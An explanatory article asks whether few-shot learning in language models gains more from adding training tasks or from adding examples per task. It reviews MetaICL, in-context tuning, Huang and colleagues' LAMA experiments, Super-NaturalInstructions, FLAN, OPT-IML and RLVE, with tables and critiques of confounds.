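# Does few-shot learning in language models depend more on the number and variety of training tasks or on the examples per task?

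## How is a language model trained to learn from examples, and what can be varied?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In-context learning lets the model do a new task without changing its weights. Someone puts a few solved examples in the prompt, adds an unsolved one, and lets the model continue the text. Researchers call the solved examples demonstrations and write k for the number in a prompt, so a 16-shot prompt has k = 16.

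Language models pick up some ability to learn from examples through ordinary training on large amounts of text. In 2021 two research groups showed that further training on a collection of practice tasks strengthens this ability. Researchers can expand such a collection by adding more tasks or more varied ones, or by adding more examples of the tasks already there. Both take effort, and it is far from obvious which helps a model more on a task it has not been trained on.

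### In-context learning before any special training

The term spread with GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI tested it in three conditions: few-shot, with as many demonstrations as would fit in the model's input (typically 10 to 100); one-shot, with a single demonstration; and zero-shot, with only a plain-language instruction. On CoQA, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with the instruction alone, 84.0 with one demonstration and 85.0 with several, so most of its ability on this benchmark did not depend on demonstrations.

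The GPT-3 researchers left open what "learning" means here. Their terms cover both a model that works out a new task from the prompt and one that only recognises a task from training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, quotes this caveat and adds that practitioners often use "in-context learning" only where the model seems to be learning something new.

Because ordinary training does not aim directly at learning from examples, untuned models tend to favour whichever answer appeared last in the demonstrations. Shuffling the same examples can therefore change the result.

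### The training procedure

*MetaICL* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) and *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) both took a model that had finished its ordinary training and trained it further on many tasks. Every prompt included demonstrations, so that the training prompts looked just like the test prompts. This further training is called meta-training.

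1. Pick one task from the training collection.
2. Draw k+1 solved examples of that task.
3. Write out the first k with their answers, then the input of the last one without its answer.
4. Adjust the weights so that the missing answer becomes more probable.

The next round may use a very different task. After thousands of rounds, the researchers freeze the weights and test the model on target tasks, which they kept out of the training collection. Each target task comes with k demonstrations in the same layout.

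Take the task "country to capital" with k = 3. Suppose the draw yields France, Japan, Kenya and Peru, each with its capital. The prompt is then:

```
France → Paris
Japan → Tokyo
Kenya → Nairobi
Peru →
```

The answer to predict is "Lima". On its own, "Peru →" could just as well continue with "Spanish" or "South America", but the three lines above it rule those out. The fact that Lima is the capital of Peru has to be in the model's weights already, and the demonstrations only show which fact is wanted. If the next round draws the task "person to native language", the layout stays the same but the rule changes, and a model can do well on both prompts by inferring the rule from the demonstrations. It may not learn to do this, and Chen and colleagues write only that they "hope" the model learns to use the examples.

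Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning Distillation*, give the training objective in its cleanest form. With the symbols adapted slightly, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}-\log p_\theta\left(y \mid x, S_k^x\right)$$

θ is the model's weights, and T is the number of training tasks, indexed by t. $D_t$ is the set of examples for task t, each an input x with its correct output y. $S_k^x$ is the set of k demonstrations from the same task that come before x in the prompt. The term $p_\theta(y \mid x, S_k^x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct output, given the demonstrations and the input. The negative logarithm turns that probability into a penalty, which is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. If the model assigns "Lima" a probability of 0.2, the prompt above adds 1.61 to the total. Training adjusts the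 weights to make the total small.

Chen and colleagues also include a written task instruction with the demonstrations that the model conditions on. Min and colleagues sample a task and then examples from it, whereas the formula sums over all examples from all tasks. This difference matters only if some tasks have many more examples than others, because the sum then gives the larger tasks more weight.

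### What the first experiments gained

Min and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a model with 770 million weights, which was small even for 2021. They trained it on 61 tasks with at least 10,000 examples each, then tested it on 26 tasks with less data, using 16 demonstrations per prompt. The average score, which combines accuracy with a similar measure for classification tasks, rose from 38.2 for the untuned model to 43.3. They also ran a "channel" version, in which the model predicts the input from the answer, and its score rose from 43.1 to 49.1.

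The gain depended on which type of task the researchers held out. When they held out every task on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), the plain version's score on those tasks still rose from 34.0 to 49.0. When they held out every paraphrase task, its score on those fell from 33.7 to 33.1, although the channel version improved on them too.

As a control, Min and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same 61 tasks without demonstrations, and tested it without them. It scored 35.6, lower than the untuned model scored with demonstrations. At this size, then, training on many tasks did little by itself, and most of the benefit came from training with demonstrations in the prompt.

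Chen and colleagues worked with models of 110 to 900 million weights and at most five demonstrations. They tested on LAMA, a benchmark of facts in which each relation (such as a country and its capital) counts as one task and the model has to pick the right word out of 21,000. Their in-context tuning beat the untuned models there by 7.6 points on average. On BinaryClfs, a set of 204 yes-or-no classification tasks, the average gain was 10.6 points on a scale where 50 is chance. In-context tuning also reduced the variance caused by reordering the demonstrations, by 68% on LAMA and 83% on BinaryClfs.

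*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning, training models on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and testing them on unseen ones such as Mastermind. According to Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, people increasingly use training with in-context examples instead of standard fine-tuning to adapt a model to one particular task.

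### Four quantities and a budget

Someone who builds a training collection can change four things, and they are easy to confuse.

The task count, T, is the number of different tasks, and examples per task, N, is the number of distinct solved examples available for each. Both differ from k, the number of demonstrations in one prompt. Min and colleagues had about 13,400 examples per task on average and showed the model 16 of them at a time, plus the one to solve. A small N limits the number of distinct inputs and answers, but it still allows many different prompts. Fifty examples give more than 95 million combinations of five demonstrations and a question, even ignoring the order of the demonstrations.

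The fourth quantity, task variety, is how much the tasks differ in format, subject or required skill. A collection of 240 tasks that all involve classifying product reviews as positive or negative has a high T but much less variety than a collection of 30 tasks that range from translation to arithmetic.

Published studies use very different training tasks. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled 1,616 language tasks with written definitions in *Super-NaturalInstructions* and used 757 of them to train their English models. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated artificial tasks in *MachineLearningLM*, where each task is a random table with a hidden rule that links the columns to a label.

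| Study | Training tasks (T) | Examples per task (N) | Demonstrations (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 61 | about 13,400 | 16 |
| Chen and colleagues, LAMA | about 22 | about 410 | up to 5 |
| Huang and colleagues, LAMA | 30 | about 390 | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 757 | about 3,100 | 2, plus a definition |
| Dong and colleagues | about 3 million | at most 1,074 | up to 1,024 |

In Dong and colleagues' row, N (examples per task) and k (demonstrations per prompt) can be nearly equal, because each artificial task supplies a single long prompt, with up to 1,024 demonstrations and 50 questions, before training moves on to a new task. At the other extreme, T (the number of training tasks) is 1. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) took 23 hard reasoning tasks and trained a separate model for each, with demonstrations in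 the prompts. With N = 30 and a 27-billion-weight model, average accuracy was 72.3%, against 62.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 64.6% for prompting alone. Each model was tested on new questions from the task it had trained on, so the result measures how well a model learns one task, not how well it learns unseen ones.

The data budget, or total number of training examples, is T times N. Thirty tasks with 400 examples each make 12,000 examples, as do 240 tasks with 50 examples each. Huang and colleagues trained on roughly this many when they reduced the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately. If each example is used once as the question to solve, both collections produce 12,000 prompts, and with the same k, each example also appears equally often as a demonstration. The two collections would therefore have the same number of prompts and take the same computing time.

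The first collection has 30 rules with 400 different inputs each, so the model has a good chance to learn those rules thoroughly. The second has 240 rules with only 50 inputs each, so the model sees less of each rule but gets more practice at working out which rule applies.

The exchange is not always possible, however. There are fewer than 200 countries, so "country to capital" cannot supply 400 examples unless provinces and former states count too. For tasks like that, the only way to increase the budget is to add more tasks.

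### More demonstrations, or a written instruction

Unlike T and N, k can change after training, because anyone can add demonstrations to a prompt. The benefit often levels off early. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five models of 3 to 9 billion weights on natural language inference in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* They found that a few demonstrations covering each label worked as well as or better than larger numbers, though results varied somewhat between models and datasets. In *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, eight demonstrations had no consistent advantage over four. Models with instruction tuning (training to follow written requests) gained little from any number of demonstrations, while some untuned models improved by more than ten points.

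Dong and colleagues report the opposite for their 7-billion-weight model, whose accuracy kept rising as the number of demonstrations grew from 8 to 1,024, most likely because it was trained on long prompts. However, they tested it on tables of numbers, where finding a hidden rule may take hundreds of rows, whereas a few sentences are enough to show what natural language inference is.

A prompt can also specify the task with an instruction. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) words the capitals task as "Output the capital city of the given country", which could replace all three demonstrations in the prompt above. Many experiments on the number of training tasks test models with an instruction and no examples, so their results may not apply to in-context learning.

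Wang and colleagues tested how a 3-billion-parameter model handled kinds of prompts it was not trained on, scoring its answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. After training on prompts with only a task definition, the model scored 45.0 on unseen tasks when given a definition and 36.4 when given two examples instead. After training on prompts with only two examples, it scored 49.3 with two examples and 22.4 with a definition. The skill gained in training is thus partly specific to the kind of prompt used.

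Training on both kinds removes most of the problem. Wang and colleagues trained a model on a definition plus two examples, and it scored 42.1 with the definition alone, 49.0 with the examples alone and 54.3 with both. *The Flan Collection* (2023) extends the finding to training sets that mix prompts with and without demonstrations. Including demonstrations in as little as 5% of the training prompts markedly improved performance on instruction-only prompts, and omitting them from 10% or more improved performance on prompts that had them.

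## What happened when tasks and examples per task were both cut?

In December 2022 Huang and colleagues varied both quantities in one set-up, with k fixed at 5. In one series of runs they kept all 30 training tasks and cut the examples to an eighth. In the other they kept the examples and cut the tasks to 3. Cutting examples lowered performance by about 2%, and cutting tasks lowered it by more than 10%. This was a side experiment in a paper mainly about how to make small models copy large ones.

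### Facts as tasks

The tasks come from the LAMA benchmark, which *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced to test how many facts a language model learns in ordinary training. A fact in LAMA has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. A template turns it into a sentence with a gap ("Dante was born in ___"), and the score depends on how highly the model ranks the right word. Huang and colleagues used the part of LAMA built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, which covers 41 relations.

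BERT models learn by filling in hidden words instead of continuing a text, so the gaps suit them. Huang and colleagues used three of these models, with 25, 110 and 336 million weights.

They also used a harder, filtered version of the questions. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, had noticed that BERT often guessed from the look of a name. It got the native language of the French actor Jean Marais right, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, who is also French. The three removed questions whose subject gives the answer away, such as what Christmas Island is named after. This left 160 of the 645 "named after" questions, and the score of the 110-million-weight model, BERT-base, fell from 61.6 to 5.0.

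Of the 41 relations, 30 were used for training, 5 for checking progress during training (validation), and 6 as target tasks. The target tasks were religion, official language, "named after", the original network of a television programme, "part of", and twin towns. The training relations included capitals, continents, birthplaces, employers, record labels and musical instruments.

Huang and colleagues report two measures, each averaged over the six targets. Precision@1 is the percentage of questions on which the model's top answer is right, and precision@10 is the percentage on which the right answer is among its top ten. After meta-training on all 30 relations, BERT-base scored 23.9 on precision@1 and 53.8 on precision@10. The largest model scored 28.3 and 58.7, and the smallest 14.9 and 47.7.

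### The two series of cuts

The whole collection has about 16,000 examples, or roughly 390 per relation. On that average, the runs looked like this:

| Run | T | N, average | Data budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 30 | 390 | 11,700 |
| Half the examples | 30 | 195 | 5,900 |
| A quarter of the examples | 30 | 98 | 2,900 |
| An eighth of the examples | 30 | 49 | 1,500 |
| 15 tasks | 15 | 390 | 5,900 |
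| 7 tasks | 7 | 390 | 2,700 |
| 3 tasks | 3 | 390 | 1,200 |

Huang and colleagues repeated each cut in examples with five random seeds and averaged the scores. They had found that the result depended on which tasks they drew, so they drew five different random sets for each number of tasks. Five sets are a small sample, since there are 4,060 ways to choose 3 relations out of 30.

They attribute the loss of more than 10% to using an eighth of the tasks. An eighth of 30 is 3.75, so the figure presumably comes from the runs with 3 tasks, a tenth of the total. The mismatch slightly exaggerates the contrast with cutting examples, but it is too small to account for a fivefold difference.

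The size of the losses is less clear, because Huang and colleagues give them only as percentages, without naming the model or the metric or saying whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original score. If the figures are shares of BERT-base's scores, 2% is about 0.5 points of precision@1 or 1.1 points of precision@10, and 10% is about 2.4 or 5.4 points. If they are percentage points, a 10-point drop would take BERT-base's precision@1 from 23.9 to just below 14. Chen and colleagues measured 14.1 for an untuned BERT-base on a related version of the benchmark, so training on three tasks would have barely improved the model. Precision@10 seems the likelier metric, because Huang and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training.

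For comparison, Chen and colleagues found that raising the number of demonstrations from 1 to 5 lifted a meta-trained BERT-base from 16.3 to 19.6. Cutting the tasks to 3 therefore probably hurt performance about as much as removing several demonstrations, while cutting the examples per task hurt it much less.

The last rows of the two series also use similar total amounts of data. Thirty tasks with 49 examples each make about 1,500 examples, and three tasks with 390 each make about 1,200. Training on the thirty tasks gave clearly better results.

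### Copying a larger model

Huang and colleagues tested distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Ordinary meta-training rewards only the correct answer, so after "Peru →" every word except "Lima" counts as equally wrong. With distillation, the student also learns from the probability the teacher gives each of the 21,000 candidate words. A teacher might put 0.7 on Lima, 0.1 on Cusco and almost nothing on Bolivia. From this, the student can learn that a Peruvian city is the right kind of answer. Huang and colleagues started training with the teacher's probabilities and gradually shifted the weight to the correct answers.

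With the largest model as teacher, BERT-base improved from 23.9 to 25.2 on precision@1 and from 53.8 to 56.2 on precision@10. The smallest model improved from 14.9 to 16.8 on precision@1. The gains were modest, but they held at every number of tasks and were larger when there were few tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's guidance partly makes up for the missing tasks. This is plausible, since the teacher's probabilities give the student much more information about each question than a single right answer does. If the teacher had itself trained on all 30 relations, its probabilities would also pass on some of what it had learned from relations the student never saw.

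They also tried having the student copy the teacher on general text (Wikipedia articles) as well as on the in-context prompts. This did not help on unseen tasks. BERT-base scored 24.3 on precision@1, compared with 25.2 when it copied the teacher on in-context prompts alone. Across the two benchmarks, adding general text gave similar or worse results in five of six teacher-student pairings.

Copying on general text as well helped when the target tasks were part of the training. The student trained on 32 examples from each of the 41 relations and then answered new questions about the same relations. Adding general text raised BERT-base's precision@1 from 23.7 to 27.2. Huang and colleagues conjecture that general text supplies content, which helps on tasks the model has practised, but that absorbing too much content about the training tasks interferes with learning new ones.

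Lack of practice with demonstrations may be part of the explanation, since nine in ten of the student's training steps went to general text. It is unlikely to be all of it, because the mixture was the same in the experiment where general text helped. General text alone did not help either. The smallest model scored 1.6 after copying on it, against 1.7 with no further training.

Distillation of this kind still gives small gains on larger models. In *Beyond Output Matching*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025) applied a close relative of the method to Llama 2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. They trained it on 12,000 prompts from CrossFit, a varied collection of language tasks, and tested it on general knowledge, reasoning puzzles, school mathematics, logic and programming. The model averaged 29.0 before this training, 29.5 after ordinary meta-training, 29.4 after learning to copy a 13-billion-weight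 teacher, and 30.2 after learning to copy a 70-billion-weight teacher. Each figure has a margin of 0.2 to 0.4, so only the last is a clear improvement. Meta-training added very little here, either because the model was larger or because the target tasks were so unlike the training tasks.

### What Huang and colleagues concluded

Because cutting examples hurt performance only slightly, the researchers infer that meta-training "doesn't rely much on the contents of each meta-training task". They suspect that the model mainly learns to read the in-context format, in which the lines before the question are solved examples and the answer should follow the same pattern. Cutting tasks hurt performance more, so they infer that the model learns more from the distribution of tasks (roughly, the range it sees in training) than from the exact contents of each one.

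The two conclusions are slightly in tension. All 30 relations use the same format, so the model should learn it nearly as well from 3 relations as from 30. If the model learned only to read the format, cutting the number of tasks should have done little harm. It must have learned something more from the range of relations, but these experiments cannot show what. Other evidence is needed to tell whether the model really ignores the contents of its tasks.

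One reason extra examples of a LAMA relation might do little for other relations is that a model can learn shortcuts specific to that relation. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained a simple classifier that looks only at the words in the subject's name. On "member of", one of Huang and colleagues' training relations, it answered 59.6% of questions correctly, compared with 2.2% for always guessing the most common answer. It had learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Another 300 examples of "member of" would make a model better at such shortcuts, which don't help it work out which network first showed a television programme.

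### How fair was the comparison?

The biggest problem is that Huang and colleagues cut the tasks almost as far as they could but left enough examples per task. With an eighth of the examples, each relation still had about 49, nearly ten times the five demonstrations in a prompt. A five-shot prompt needs at least six examples, and six allow only six different prompts, ignoring order, compared with tens of millions for 49. The result shows that examples matter little above about 50 per task, but not what happens at 20 or 10, where a shortage might start to hurt performance.

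The number of examples per relation varies widely around the average. By Poerner and colleagues' count, the training relations in the filtered benchmark have between 189 and 996 questions each. An eighth of the smallest is about 24, still four times the minimum. They count about 27,100 questions across all 41 relations, well above the 16,000 that Huang and colleagues give, so the data must have been trimmed further. Without that trimming, an eighth would have averaged about 80 examples per relation.

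Neither series varied T and N together. No run used, say, 7 tasks with 49 examples each, so the results don't show whether extra examples help more when tasks are scarce. They might when there are only 3 relations to learn from.

Cutting the tasks also usually removed the training relations most like the targets. For example, the training relation "has part" is the inverse of the target "part of". The model always trained on "has part" when it had the full collection, but a random draw of 3 relations includes it only one time in ten. Each of the two training relations whose answers are languages, which resemble the target "official language", is just as likely to be left out. Some of the 10% loss may therefore come from losing relations similar to the targets rather than from having fewer tasks.

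Training length is another possible confound. Huang and colleagues trained for up to 60 passes through the data in batches of 48, stopping early if the validation score went long enough without improving. Each pass takes about 244 batches with the full collection, 30 with an eighth of the examples, and about 24 with 3 tasks. If they kept these settings for the cuts, the model got far fewer weight updates on the smaller collections, and the early stop could have come after very little training. This affects both series almost equally, so it cannot explain the gap between them, but it may have inflated both losses. They also appear to have kept all 5 validation relations throughout, which someone with only 3 tasks could not do.

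There are only six target relations, and their scores vary widely. Poerner and colleagues' figures for BERT-base, with no tuning and no demonstrations, are 0.4 for religion, 1.5 for twin towns, 5.0 for "named after", 12.6 for "part of", 18.8 for original network and 52.9 for official language. Official language makes up more than half of the total. A change of 12 points on that one relation moves the six-task average by 2 points, as much as the whole drop from cutting the examples on the most generous reading. Chen and colleagues avoided this weakness by dividing their relations into eight groups and rotating them so that every relation was a target once.

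Some of the low scores probably reflect the benchmark more than the models. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) point out in *BEAR* that LAMA accepts only one answer per question, even when several are true. For example, when a question asks for a country that borders Germany, LAMA accepts Poland but marks Denmark wrong. Questions about twin towns have the same problem when a town has several twins.

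They also found that 72% of the questions about continents have the answer "Antarctica", because the sample contains so many small islands. Five random demonstrations would almost always include "Antarctica", so a model could usually be right by repeating it. Zhong and colleagues found that always guessing a relation's most common answer scores 23.8 on the filtered questions, more than the 21.8 that BERT-base scored with hand-written prompts.

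Chen and colleagues had run into this in early experiments, where models gained accuracy by favouring answers already seen in the prompt. They removed questions until no answer made up as much as 2.5% of a relation, which left 29 relations. Huang and colleagues kept the continent relation, which could never meet that limit because there are only seven continents. Their models could therefore gain accuracy in training by copying a common answer from the demonstrations. Fifty examples probably teach copying as well as 400 do, which would make the number of examples look less important than it is for tasks where copying fails. Copying does much less to explain why 30 tasks beat 3.

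Huang and colleagues also trained models from the GPT-2 family on 43 tasks from a second benchmark, CrossFit, including spam detection, sentiment, paraphrase and fact-checking, and tested them on 20 others. Distillation helped on CrossFit too, but they did not repeat either series of cuts there. The 2% and 10% figures therefore both come from a benchmark where every task is to fill in one missing word in a fact.

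## Do larger studies of language models find the same pattern?

Huang and colleagues made their cuts on one benchmark with 30 training tasks. Earlier in 2022, Wang and colleagues varied both the number of tasks and the examples per task on a far larger collection and found a similar pattern. Adding tasks kept raising the score on unseen tasks, while adding examples to each task soon stopped helping. Other groups have increased the number of tasks for models of up to 137 billion weights and mostly found gains too, but hardly any of them varied the number of examples. There is therefore much more evidence that extra tasks help than that extra examples don't.

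### Up to 757 tasks, with examples varied too

Wang and colleagues collected tasks from 88 people through an open call. Some tasks came from existing datasets and others were invented, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. The team sorted the tasks into 76 types and kept 12 whole types for testing. They also removed any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 English tasks for training and 119 for testing. Each prompt had a definition of the task and two demonstrations.

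They then trained their 3-billion-weight model, a version of Google's T5, on random subsets of the 757 tasks. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised the score for word overlap by roughly the same amount, about 2.3 points. The model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and 54.3 with all 757, and the trend still held at 757.

If each doubling of the number of training tasks adds the same gain, each gain takes twice as many new tasks as the last. The paper's largest English model, with 11 billion weights, scored 62.0 on the unseen tasks. The same base model scored 74.3 after training directly on the test tasks, with 1,000 examples of each. If the 11-billion-weight model also gained 2.3 points per doubling, closing that gap would take more than five further doublings, or around 30,000 tasks. Using a larger model is one alternative to adding tasks. A 770-million-weight T5 trained on all 757 tasks scored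 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-weight model trained on 128, so roughly six times as many tasks made up for a model a quarter of the size.

In a separate series of experiments, Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples per task. The score levelled off at 64 examples, about 2% of what the average task in the collection offers. Huang and colleagues similarly found that cutting to about 49 examples per task did little harm. Wang and colleagues warn that using many examples lengthens training and may make the model fit its training tasks too closely.

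The researchers trained models of this size for two passes through the data, so runs with more examples per task also got more weight updates. Beyond 64 examples, neither the extra examples nor the extra training raised the score, which makes the plateau more convincing. In the series on tasks, the smaller collections probably got less training too, so part of the drop in score at low T may come from that.

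They also seem to have varied the number of examples only with the full set of tasks, so the plateau at 64 applies when tasks are plentiful and could come later for someone who has only ten tasks. A larger random subset also tends to include more types of task, so T and variety rose together.

### Adding one kind of task at a time

A year earlier, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) had tested the effect of adding training tasks in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, using a Google model with 137 billion weights. They rewrote 62 datasets as plain-language instructions and grouped them into 12 clusters of similar tasks. The trained model is called FLAN. For this experiment, they held out three clusters: natural language inference, commonsense reasoning, and answering factual questions without a text to consult. They then increased the number of training clusters from one to seven,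 adding those with the most datasets first.

The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising with seven training clusters. Every test prompt in this series had an instruction and no demonstrations. The researchers later found that demonstrations improved FLAN on every type of task, but did not repeat the series with demonstrations.

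The number and variety of tasks rose together here by design, since each new cluster added both new datasets and a new kind of task. In a follow-up experiment that partly separates the two, Wei and colleagues kept all seven clusters and compared one dataset per cluster with up to four. Models trained on the larger set scored almost 10% higher on average, so extra tasks helped even when they were of kinds already included. The extra datasets also added examples, but each dataset could supply up to 30,000, far more than the number at which Wang and colleagues saw a plateau. Training length doesn't explain the gain either, because all the models trained for 30,000 steps.

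The same experiment gave each dataset one, four or ten differently worded instructions. The researchers had written the extra wordings to keep the model from relying on any one phrasing. The extra wordings made little difference with one dataset per cluster and none with four, so rewording a task was not a substitute for adding another.

Wei and colleagues report one result that goes against the general pattern. Training on about 40 datasets improved performance on unseen tasks only for models with 68 or 137 billion weights, and made it worse for models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggest that learning the 40 tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity. But Wang and colleagues' 3-billion-weight model did far better on unseen tasks than an untuned 11-billion-weight model, which scored 30.2. Wang and colleagues used many more tasks and fuller prompts, with definitions averaging 57 words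 and two solved examples, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### From 16 tasks to 1,531

The most detailed scaling results come from *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022). The Meta team combined eight existing collections into a set of about 2,000 tasks and trained OPT-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights, on different numbers of them. They used random sets of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, each containing the smaller sets, as well as all 1,531 tasks available for training. Every run lasted 2,000 steps, regardless of the number of tasks.

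They tested each model with an instruction alone and with an instruction plus five demonstrations. The tests covered task types absent from training, new tasks of types seen in training, and new questions from the training tasks themselves. The table averages the models' scores over four absent types (cause and effect, grammar correction, stereotype detection and word analogies) and over three training types (dialogue, question answering and summarisation). Most of the scores measure word overlap.

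| Training tasks (T) | Absent types, instruction only | Absent types, with 5 demonstrations | Training tasks, instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.4 | 61.3 | 44.0 |
| 64 | 40.0 | 65.3 | 45.1 |
| 256 | 46.1 | 70.5 | 44.4 |
| 1,024 | 53.5 | 72.7 | 44.9 |
| 1,531 | 54.5 | 70.7 | 44.2 |

With an instruction alone, each fourfold increase in tasks up to 1,024 added about 6 or 7 points, much like the log-linear growth that Wang and colleagues found. With demonstrations, the model's score started far higher and rose less. Most of the improvement came by 256 tasks, and the score fell by 2 points between 1,024 and 1,531. That drop may be chance, because each set contains the smaller ones and the whole series therefore depends on a single sample of training tasks.

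The cause-and-effect tasks help to explain the difference. After training on 16 tasks, the model scored 17.1 with an instruction alone and 50.3 with five demonstrations. After training on 1,531 tasks, it scored 62.1 with an instruction alone and 59.6 with five demonstrations. On these tasks, five demonstrations could supply most of what the model learned from the extra training tasks, which was probably what kind of answer to give. Studies that test with instructions alone, such as Wei and colleagues', therefore probably overstate how much few-shot learning depends on the number of training tasks.

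On word analogies, the number of training tasks mattered with demonstrations too. Increasing it from 16 to 1,531 raised the score with demonstrations from 33.1 to 55.9, while the instruction-only score rose only from 8.3 to 13.5. An analogy puzzle is hard to describe in words but easy to show, and training on more tasks made the model better at using the examples.

These models seem to have trained on prompts without demonstrations, so they were not meta-trained in the sense used so far. In separate runs, Iyer and colleagues put demonstrations into some of the training prompts. With a suitable separator between the examples, the average score on five-shot prompts rose from 49.3 to between 50.9 and 52.0. They did not repeat the task series with this kind of training, so it is unclear whether the curve would flatten at the same point.

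Iyer and colleagues also increased the number of task categories, from four large ones with 673 tasks in total to all 93. Averaged over all their tests, the score with an instruction alone rose slightly, from 42.2 to 44.7, while the score with five demonstrations went from 56.9 to 56.0. In their experiment varying the number of tasks, training on 1,024 tasks drawn from the whole collection also gave an average of 56.9 with demonstrations, the same as training on 673 tasks from four categories. At that scale, adding more kinds of task did little to improve scores when the model was given examples.

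They did not vary the number of distinct examples per task, but did vary how much weight large datasets got in training. Without a limit, a dataset with 100,000 examples would appear 200 times as often as one with 500. They tried capping each dataset's weight at the equivalent of 128 to 16,384 examples, and also tried no effective cap. Every cap gave a better average result than none. A cap of 4,096 gave the best result, and 128 came close. A cap changes how often the model trains on a task but leaves all its examples available, so this is only indirect evidence about the number of examples per task. It does suggest that a dataset with more examples shouldn't get a proportionally larger share of the training.

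### One to twelve datasets for a single kind of task

In *Meta In-Context Learning Makes Large Language Models Better*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied relation extraction, which means identifying how two things in a sentence are related (for instance, that one river is a tributary of another). They meta-trained models of 117 million to 7 billion weights on 12 datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They then tested the models with and without demonstrations on two benchmarks outside the training collection.

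The scaling experiment used 1, 4, 8 or all 12 datasets, with three random seeds to see how much the choice of datasets mattered. On average, scores rose with the number of datasets, as Min and colleagues had found for their own tasks, but the choice of datasets also had a substantial effect.

Differences in the amount of training data make it hard to isolate the effect of T in this series. The researchers capped each dataset at 10,000 examples, but one has only 922 and another 1,366, so one single-dataset run could have had about eleven times as much data as another. Li and colleagues name these unequal sizes as one likely cause of the spread, along with how closely a dataset's subject matches the test. The total number of examples also grew with T, to about 83,000 for all 12 datasets, although every run had the same limit on training steps.

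The other difficulty is what counts as a task. Each of these datasets contains several kinds of relation, and Huang and colleagues would have counted each relation as a separate task. A model trained on one relation-extraction dataset has therefore seen more variety than a model trained on one LAMA relation. But all 12 datasets involve the same kind of work and differ mainly in subject (news, disease and science, among others) and in their lists of relations, so variety rose less with T here than in the broad collections.

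The researchers also varied the number of demonstrations in the training prompts from 0 to 32. Scores on tests with demonstrations improved until the training prompts had close to 16, but scores on tests without them improved only up to about 8. They attributed the limit near 16 to the length of text the model can take in.

### Reinforcement learning on many environments

All the models discussed so far learned from examples with known answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The counterpart of a task is an environment, which here means a program that sets problems of one kind and scores the answers. An environment can often produce as many problems as needed, so N is effectively unlimited.

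In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such environments by hand. The tasks include sorting a list of numbers, solving a Sudoku, and finding the point where a function is smallest. They held out 50 environments and trained four models, three with 1.5 billion weights and one with 7 billion, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the rest. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems, 50 from each held-out environment, stated in words and without demonstrations.

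For all four models, more training environments gave higher accuracy on the held-out ones. Zeng and colleagues point out that one environment can already supply endless problems, so more data of the same kind cannot be enough. This complements the language experiments, where Wang and colleagues found that extra examples stopped helping when there were hundreds of tasks.

The sets are nested, so the series again relies on a single draw of tasks. This matters most at the low end, where the result for T = 1 depends entirely on which environment the researchers picked, since sorting numbers may prepare a model for the test much better or worse than solving Sudokus. Variety also rose with T. Because the researchers never limited the number of problems, the experiment cannot show how few problems per environment would be enough.

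They did find that it matters which problems an environment generates. In the RLVE method, each environment's difficulty moves up a level when the model gets 90% of the problems at the current top level right. A model trained only on easy sorting problems mastered them and then stopped learning. The researchers also trained all four models on the same 256 environments with a fixed, wide range of difficulty. These runs did worse than the adaptive ones, although the fixed range covered every level the adaptive runs had reached. With an unlimited N, the useful quantity is the number of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

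They then took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training set of about 136,000 problems. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average score on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing to train it on the original problems raised the score by only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing. The new environments also supplied new problems with adaptive difficulty, so the larger gain can't be credited entirely to the number of tasks.

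*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* comes closer to in-context learning. Its method, ORBIT, gives the model three attempts at the same game and keeps the earlier attempts in the prompt, so the model's own attempts take the place of demonstrations. The researchers trained the model on five games, with 512 versions of each, and tested it on two unseen ones: Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence, and a maze that the model could see only one square at a time.

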